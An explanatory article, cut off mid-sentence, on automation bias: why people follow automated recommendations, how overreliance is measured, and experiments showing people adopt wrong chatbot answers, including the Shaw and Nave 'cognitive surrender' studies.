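# Why people defer to automated recommendations, and how generative AI strengthens the tendency

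## What does it mean to defer to an automated recommendation?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers later documented it with medical software. It can arise with any decision aid, which is a system that gives a person a recommendation, an alert or an answer but leaves the decision to them. A cockpit's warning computer is a decision aid, and so is a chatbot when somebody asks it whether two medicines are safe to take together.

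In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that isolates the tendency fairly cleanly. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events across eight trials. Half the students had only these instruments, while the other half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong instructions. According to Aviation Today, they told both groups that the instruments were always right.

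The aid was right on 88 events. On six others it gave no prompt although the instruments showed that a response was needed, and on another six it made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Skitka reports in *Automation*, the team's final report to NASA, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Missing a problem because the system did not point it out is an omission error. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. Following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it is a commission error. The unaided students could not make this error because they received no recommendations.

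The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct and about 6 fewer when it was silent or wrong. At those rates, the advantage would have vanished if the aid had failed on roughly one event in five instead of one in eight, assuming the students behaved the same way, which they might not have. The percentages are specific to this experiment, in which students worked for course credit, a joystick kept their hands and eyes busy, and the experimenters had planted the errors. But both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so general inattention is an unlikely explanation for the extra misses.

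The formal definition of automation bias also comes from Mosier, working with other colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes it: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, so someone who takes the short cut shows automation bias even when the aid is right. Later authors often use the term more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which emphasises the results of the short cut more than the short cut itself. Using separate terms avoids confusion. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, and automation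 bias can keep its older sense.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a system less because one assumes it works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found it in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch an error at the end of a shift or when the system has a good record. A student in the flight experiment who stopped checking the gauges because the aid usually reported problems was complacent, and omission errors followed. Complacency describes commission errors less well, because the aid had just named a particular gauge or waypoint, and one look would have shown that it was wrong. The 2010 review nevertheless treats complacency and automation bias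 as overlapping, with attention central to both.

### Trust and reliance

The aided students underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed two thirds of its false instructions. On average, they guessed that it had announced 81% of events and given correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who believed the aid had given more wrong instructions tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). The causation could run either way, since students who checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

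In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They define trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the system, but people can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also rely on systems they distrust when they have to.

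The distinction matters in practice because a questionnaire about trust is much easier to run than an experiment on behaviour. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, after researchers reminded them that they had five other indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false message. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have concluded that these pilots check the message against other indicators before acting.

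### How researchers measure deference

The simplest behavioural measure is the follow rate, the share of recommendations that a person adopts. It is of little use on its own, because someone who adopts 90% of an excellent aid's advice gets the same score as someone who adopts 90% of a terrible aid's advice. Researchers therefore need separate rates for right and wrong advice.

Even the rate at which people follow wrong advice can overstate how much damage the advice does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is wrong on 40 of them. The person follows 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations, a follow rate of 60%. But in 10 of those 24 cases the person would have made the same mistake alone, so the aid caused an error in only 14 of the 40 cases, or 35%.

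To find those 10 cases, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered without help. One way is to have the person answer, see the advice, and answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this procedure. Another way is to give the same questions to a second group without the aid, as Skitka's team did with the unannounced events, and compare the two groups' results. This comparison yields only an average difference, so it cannot show which individual errors the advice caused. Asking for a first answer can show this, but it makes people do some of their own search for evidence, and automation bias consists of skipping that search. Hardly anyone writes down an answer before consulting a chatbot, so experiments that require one may well find less deference than occurs in ordinary use.

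Adding the 60 right recommendations completes the invented case:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | 14 | spoiled a right answer |
| right | wrong | right | 16 | none; the person resisted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | none visible |
| wrong | right | right | 15 | repaired a wrong answer |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | none; the person resisted |
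| right | right | right | 40 | none visible |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the 14 spoiled answers as over-reliance, because nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. The older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts all 24 accepted errors. So two papers can report over-reliance rates of 35% and 60% for the same behaviour.

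Two other ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice, here 16 of 30, or 53%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice, here 15 of 20, or 75%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, along with a "switch fraction" that counts switches whether the advice was right or wrong. The person in the example switched in 29 of 50 disagreements, or 58%.

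Accuracy is the most common measure (16 of the 22 experiments report it), but on its own it can hide both the help and the harm an aid does. In the example, the aid corrected 15 of the person's answers and spoiled 14, yet accuracy shows only a rise from 70 right answers to 71. The choice of comparison matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These large gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and a comparison with unaided readings would probably show smaller differences.

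Rates of deference are also confusing because studies use different denominators. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 65% commission rate in the flight experiment. The 6% is a share of all cases, many of which presumably came with sound advice or with a clinician who was already wrong, while the 65% is a share of wrong recommendations only. In the invented example, one person's behavior on one afternoon gives 14% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

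There is a more basic objection to calling every accepted error overreliance, which is that the verdict depends on hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to experiments in which people with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. That suggests they should have followed it more. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong recommendations, so by the usual definition they followed it too much. Guo and colleagues propose to define reliance as a probability,

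$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the aid's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own first answer. In words, it is how often the person goes with the aid when the two disagree. They then compare this rate with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Overreliance becomes following more often than that ideal, and a separate quantity, discrimination loss, covers following on the wrong occasions.

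The two can be measured separately in the invented case. Suppose the questions contained enough clues to tell good advice from bad every time. Ideally, the person would follow the advice in 20 of the 50 disagreements and score 90. The person followed it in 29 and scored 71. Somebody who also followed it 29 times, but chose the occasions as well as possible, would have scored 81. Of the 19 lost points, 9 come from following too often and 10 from failing to tell good advice from bad. A more accurate idea of the aid's overall accuracy might recover some of the 9, but recovering the 10 requires a closer look at each question. The method's weakness is that a researcher has to estimate the ideal score, which would be lower if the clues were poorer.

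### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

These measures suit a cockpit aid that is clearly right or wrong. They are less suited to generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images, because one chatbot answer may contain a dozen claims of mixed quality. The answer also comes with its own justification. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes such outputs as explanations as well as recommendations. Users usually have no reliable instrument beside the answer to check it against, so they have to find the contrary evidence themselves. Accepting a false answer is always overreliance, but it is also a commission error only if evidence the user has to look for counts as "available".

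The language model that writes a chatbot's answers is first trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. During this pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its mistakes, typically in predicting the next word. Post-training then rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. The model builds each answer piece by piece from the patterns it has learned (many newer models write out intermediate steps first), without having to consult a record of facts. Those patterns are enough for spelling but not for a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different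 wrong dates. They show mathematically that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks the information, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score. Models therefore hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements in the same form as true ones.

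Many chatbots can now search the web before answering. The software around the model sends a query and adds text from the pages it finds to what the model reads. The facts are fresher and the user gets links, but the model still composes the answer, and Kalai and colleagues' analysis covers models that search. Search works well on easy questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its own test uses deliberately hard questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-ups. On these, search cut the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the models it released that August, puts factual error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 60% below those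 of GPT-5.5 Instant, again on prompts chosen for difficulty rather than typical traffic. Search is best at reducing invented sources. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's false references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still did not support the content in 29.5% of claims, and for GPT-5.2-thinking that figure was 51.6%. A reader who clicked the link only to check that the paper existed would have missed most of those errors.

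## Why do people follow what a screen tells them?

To catch errors of that kind, a reader has to open the cited paper and find the passage, which can take longer than reading the chatbot's answer. That effort might explain why readers skip the check, but the students in the 1999 flight experiment skipped a check that required only a glance at a gauge on the same screen. Psychologists explain such lapses in several ways. People may be looking at something else, or they may think the check is more trouble than it is worth. They may trust the system because it has been right before, or assume that computers are right in general. They may also feel that checking is partly the machine's job. These explanations could all be true together, but they imply that people will make mistakes in different situations, so experiments can sometimes separate them.

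### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain this deference mainly through attention. People can watch only a few things closely at once. When an aid reliably reports on one of them, checking the raw evidence nearly always confirms the report, while checking a manual task usually turns up something to do. People tend to shift their attention to the manual task, so nobody is checking the evidence when the aid misses something. Errors should therefore be most common when several tasks compete for attention, as their review found.

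Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency. One likely reason is that people who practice with a reliable aid learn that they don't need to check it. Whenever the aid is right, someone who never looks at the gauges gets the same result as someone who checks them carefully. The aid was right for most events in the flight experiment, so the students had few chances to learn that looking away was a mistake.

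Expertise has a different limitation, as it helps people interpret evidence only once they have looked at it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians, half of them cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists), read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. A wrong automated diagnosis lowered accuracy from around 85% in both groups to 42% among the fellows and 27% among the others, so even the fellows misread most of those traces. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to accept a suggestion that overstated the risk of cancer, yet omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. Experts can recognise a false alarm when they examine what the system flagged, but if it flags nothing, they have no alarm to examine.

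Reading an electrocardiogram is a single task, though, so an explanation based on competing tasks doesn't fit it well. According to Romeo and Conti, an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in other single-task settings too, and linked it more closely to mental load than to multitasking. The harder it was to verify the aid's output, the more people trusted it unduly. Competing tasks therefore can't fully explain the bias, though they may be one of several things that make checking harder.

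A person who makes a commission error may never look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it and still trust the computer more. Skitka tested this by making the evidence impossible to overlook. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying an airliner. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50% for each) and the distance to the nearest airport.

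Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so someone with no preference would average zero. The students averaged 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar story about a car with an overheating engine, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check the other sources, since the preference for the computer disappeared once people could see both readings.

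The averages don't show how students differed. In the airliner story, scores bunched around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. A written story that states the reliabilities also differs from a real cockpit, because it turns the decision into a comparison of two percentages. Later research on automated aids complicates Skitka's conclusion too. It found evidence of incomplete checking, but also of people actively discounting the contrary information, and of people looking at it without taking it in. Looking without taking it in is still a failure of attention, but putting the evidence on the same screen would not fix it.

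### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. In their account, people weigh the time and mental effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from getting it right, mostly without being aware of doing so. A simplified version fits in one line. Let $p$ be the person's own estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of a check that would reveal any error. Checking is worthwhile when

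$$pL > c.$$

Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is wrong one time in twenty, and acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour. Checking an answer then saves at most three minutes on average. If the check would take ten minutes, the person saves time on average by accepting the answer, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.

The flight experiment is consistent with this, even though a glance at a gauge takes about a second. A wrong response had almost no consequences for the students, and checking the gauge took their attention away from the joystick task. On this reading, competition for attention is one of the things that determine $c$.

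Researchers had expected people to catch more of an AI system's errors if the system explained its answers, but several experiments found no such benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the account also explains this result, because reading the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

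They tested this with mazes in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies, so neither people nor the AI had a clear advantage. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the line.

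The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in the medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in the easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the hard mazes (50 by 50), where solving the puzzle alone took the most work. If the estimates are log-odds, the only reading that makes sense, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were almost six times as high without the highlighted route as with it, with a plausible range of about two to sixteen.

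The other experiments changed the effort or the reward more directly. When the AI's route appeared as a written list of steps (such as "left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as when they had no explanation. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, 114 people received a bonus of either one cent or fifty cents for each correct maze, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. If the estimates are read the same way as before, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high with the one-cent bonus as with the fifty-cent bonus. Finally, participants could give up part of their pay for the highlighted route. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for it in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted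 route than for a written one.

The bonus result is the most informative for the theory. The mazes and the AI were the same for both bonus amounts, so participants had no reason to think the AI was more reliable when the bonus was one cent. They caught more errors when the bonus was larger, so they could evidently have caught more for a cent.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers had predicted that the highlighted route would help in the medium mazes, and it didn't. Before turning to mazes, they had also run two versions of the study in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but they saw no large effect and stopped early. They suggest that their hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still too easy because participants could skim for key words. In one of the two studies, 7 of the 17 people who had the hard version without explanations described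 doing something like that. This may well be right, but whenever an explanation doesn't help, one can conclude afterwards that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. A stricter test would measure the effort of checking separately, for example by timing people, and then predict the overreliance from it. Most questions to a chatbot also resemble the Wikipedia task more than the maze, and few wrong answers are as easy to spot as a route that runs through a wall.

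### Track record

In the inequality above, $p$ is the person's own estimate, and the system's record is an obvious basis for it. Romeo and Conti call reliability the strongest influence on trust in automation. Failures, especially the first, can reduce that trust sharply. It is partly sensible to watch a more reliable system less closely, since it makes fewer errors, but people then get worse at noticing when the system is no longer reliable enough to trust.

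Suppose a user checks one answer in ten. If the system is wrong one time in 20, the user will catch an error about once in every 200 answers. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the user will catch an error about once in every 10,000. A user who responds to the clean record by checking only one answer in a hundred will catch an error about once in every 100,000, and may sincerely report never having seen the system fail. That user's estimate of $p$ then depends more on how rarely they check than on how often the system is wrong.

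If people base their trust on the successes and failures they happen to see, the order should matter even when the totals are the same. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, Nourani and colleagues varied whether 116 users saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Users who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. Explanations made users more confident but did not correct either first impression. People who knew the subject were more sensitive to the order than novices were, perhaps because they could recognise the system's early mistakes.

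But track record alone can't explain the flight experiment, because the aided students followed most of the false instructions even though they underestimated the aid. If they had followed the more reliable source, as most students did in Skitka's written scenarios, they would have gone with the gauges whenever the gauges and the aid disagreed.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. Sato and colleagues gave 40 people a tracking task alongside a warning system that was right 70% of the time. Romeo and Conti report that participants in the high-risk condition trusted the system more regardless of its reliability, particularly under a heavy workload. These participants still monitored the system effectively, so high trust does not always mean that people have stopped monitoring.

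### Beliefs about machines

People also have opinions about a system before they use it. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that computers are objective and precise, which people use as a shortcut when judging whether to believe an output. This assumption could give a recommendation authority that the particular system has not earned. To isolate the effect, a researcher has to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

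Klingbeil and colleagues studied 319 people in a game about financial cooperation. One player had to decide whether to cooperate with another, using the other player's past decisions and a piece of advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Romeo and Conti report that participants relied more on the AI, even when its advice contradicted what they could see of the other player's history. Participants had no track record for the adviser, so the label itself seems to have made a difference.

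Experienced managers may be open to the same influence. Keding and Meissner studied 150 senior executives making decisions about research and development investments. AI advice raised the quality of the executives' decisions and their confidence in those decisions. It also led them to overestimate the AI's reliability, which Romeo and Conti attribute to its perceived objectivity.

Similar experiments with doctors give less support to the idea. Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from other specialties, and attributed the advice to either an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was attributed to an AI, but both groups tended to follow advice from either source, even when it was wrong. So people don't need to believe machines are superior to follow a bad recommendation. Any confident suggestion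 may prompt them to look for evidence in its favour.

The results may conflict because people think machines are good at some things and bad at others. Klingbeil and colleagues propose that people prefer machines for calculation and mechanical tasks, and humans for social, emotional or ethical judgments. Romeo and Conti point out that this explanation does not quite fit the cooperation game, which involves both calculation and a judgment about another person. It also can't explain why people doing the same task sometimes rely too much on the AI and sometimes reject it.

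Knowledge of AI also affects how much people defer to it, but the relationship is not linear. Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 people identify aircraft and measured how often they switched their answers after an AI recommendation. Those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. The machine heuristic therefore seems to be more than a naive view of computers, since the least informed people were not the most deferential. Romeo and Conti suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about how well they understand the technology.

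Beliefs about machines may also spread from one product to another. In a study by Duan and colleagues, 45 people worked on reconnaissance photographs with what they believed was an AI agent. The researchers concluded that people may carry the trust they have learned with one AI system over to the next, but seldom assume that one person is reliable because another was. A user who has had good results from a navigation app might trust a chatbot somewhat more than is justified, even though the two have little in common.

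### Shared responsibility

People often put in less effort in a group than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If users treat a decision aid as a teammate, they may likewise leave part of the watching to it.

The aided students in the flight experiment seem to have felt something similar. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types. So did those who agreed more strongly that the aid made their responses more accurate. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. But the students answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

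If people follow an aid because they feel less responsible, making them answer for the result should help. A 1998 experiment tested this on airline pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips with opportunities for omission and commission errors, and the experimenters varied how far the pilots would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference to how well they did. In a later analysis of the same data, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check the computer and made fewer errors.

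Pilots who felt accountable double-checked more, but the feeling may not have caused the checking. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to double-check and to describe themselves as accountable. The experimenters had not assigned that feeling to anyone, and they noticed the pattern only after the planned comparison had failed. The experiment suggests that imposing accountability from outside is not a reliable way to make people check. Kupfer and colleagues found something similar when 93 people used an AI dashboard to choose between job candidates. According to Romeo and Conti, emphasising the participants' responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked, while telling them about possible errors in the system did.

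The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This makes it hard to find out from interviews whether people looked at the evidence. A pilot who recalls several signs of an engine fire may be reconstructing them from the computer's message.

Skitka also tested whether a human partner would help. This experiment used the same simulator as the 1999 one, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%, and the second person made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10% of them, far fewer than the pairs missed. Social loafing could explain this, but so could the multiplication problems,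 which distracted the second student.

### Telling the explanations apart

Trust clearly plays a part in automation bias, and many researchers have attributed the bias to excessive trust. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on an AI system, whether or not they were right to do so. Romeo and Conti conclude from their 35 studies that trust alone does not explain the bias, and that people may follow a system to reduce their mental load, even without much misplaced faith in it. In Klingbeil's cooperation game, people with a stronger general tendency to trust followed the advice less.

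The best evidence for this conclusion comes from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing the system. The maze experiment did this with a bonus, and Agudo and colleagues did it by changing the order of events. They asked people to assess a defendant's guilt with the help of an AI, and those who saw its assessment before forming their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgments towards it, is a more natural explanation for this difference than trust in the system.

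Omission and commission errors may also have partly different causes. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, some participants learned during training about both kinds of error and how to prevent them. They made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed as many unannounced events as the others. A possible explanation is that a false instruction can remind a trained person to check, whereas an unannounced event comes with no reminder. The result also qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training reduced commission errors, although participants still followed over 40% of the false instructions.

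The attention and shared responsibility explanations are much harder to separate. Both imply that people monitor less when an aid is also monitoring, so a student who ignores a gauge fits either one. An experiment to separate them would have to vary the workload and the assigned duty independently. Skitka's pairs don't settle which is right, because the second student added both another observer and another task.

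Three of the 35 studies found confirmation bias and no evidence of automation bias. People accepted advice that fit what they already thought and resisted advice that didn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, on decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a teacher with a Dutch one. A general deference to the algorithm should have affected both teachers equally. The other two studies, one of 124 police officers and one of 114 people making mental health diagnoses, also found confirmation bias.

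Romeo and Conti reply that these studies can't explain why people who are reluctant to use AI, like Gaube's radiologists, still follow its wrong advice. But a radiologist can distrust AI in general and still welcome a diagnosis that matches their first impression of the X-ray. Some of the clinicians mentioned earlier are better counterexamples, because they gave up their own correct judgment for a computer's wrong advice. Confirmation bias would have led them to keep their first answer.

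## How often do people follow generative AI when it is wrong?

Most of the aids described above gave a one-line recommendation, such as which engine was on fire or which exit to take. A chatbot answers in sentences and gives reasons, and people choose when to ask it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people do when a chatbot's answer is wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, counting a small online replication, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right.

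### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, inside the survey as often as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

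The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

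The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Like any follow rate, it includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, and the wrong answers here were already tempting. Participants without the chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often by giving the tempting answer. Those with the chatbot also chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on questions they couldn't solve.

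Comparing the two groups' accuracy avoids both problems, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or by 14 points. (The abstract rounds the fall up to 15 points, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats that number in the business school's own account of the research.)

The 14-point fall in accuracy is an average over every question on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, including the 47% on which people didn't open the chat. If an unopened chat window had no effect, the whole fall came from the other 53%, and wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those questions. In 100 such consultations, people adopted the wrong answer about 80 times. In roughly 27 of those cases they would have been right on their own, and in most of the others they would have been wrong anyway. The 27 is a net figure, since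 a few people may have spotted the chatbot's mistake and thought harder because of it.

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across the three experiments combined, they count 73.2% of the consultations where the chatbot was wrong as surrender. In 19.7%, the person rejected the advice and answered correctly, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the advice but still answered incorrectly.

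These labels describe a state of mind, but Shaw and Nave assigned them based only on the final answer. A participant who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered. One who already knew the answer and opened the chat out of curiosity would count as offloading. The 73.2% is therefore a follow rate and doesn't measure how much participants thought.

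The evidence is better on who follows wrong advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were also less affected by the chatbot's errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that, of several traits linked with being easy to persuade, a low need for cognition had the clearest relationship with being persuaded in its experiments.

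### Confidence, time pressure and rewards

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Accuracy rose less, from 46% among people working alone to about 51% among those with the chatbot, averaged across right and wrong advice. Both groups were overconfident, but the chatbot group was more overconfident. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they mostly hadn't noticed the errors.

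In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question. They were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of answering correctly.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong advice no more often than people without a timer (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Time pressure mostly made them worse at the questions. On a single question that everyone answered without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% without a timer and 32.6% with one. Right advice made up for some of this loss. Among people who used the chat at least twice, accuracy on questions with right advice fell by only about 9 points under time pressure, from 80.0% to 71.3%. With wrong advice it fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Hurried people who rejected a wrong answer also found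 the right one less often.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. These participants followed wrong advice in 57.7% of consultations, compared with 80.0% for those with neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment did not test rewards and feedback separately, so some of the improvement may have come from trying harder and some from finding out that the chatbot made mistakes.

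There is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced how much accuracy people lost to wrong advice. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with rewards and feedback got 45.5% right, compared with 30.7% for the others. But they also did much better on the one question they answered without it, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Wrong advice therefore left them about 19 points below their unaided accuracy, and the others about 12 points below. The difference between these drops could be chance, because each person answered only one unaided question. A likely reason that rewards and feedback didn't shrink the drop is that people who try harder get more answers right on their own, so they have more to lose from wrong advice.

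### Declining to answer

Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people ended up right or wrong. Outside a test, somebody who doesn't know the answer can also suspend judgment by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this choice in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained mainly on text is likely to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Its answer for Monica's vehicle was a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. When the researchers tried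 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest.

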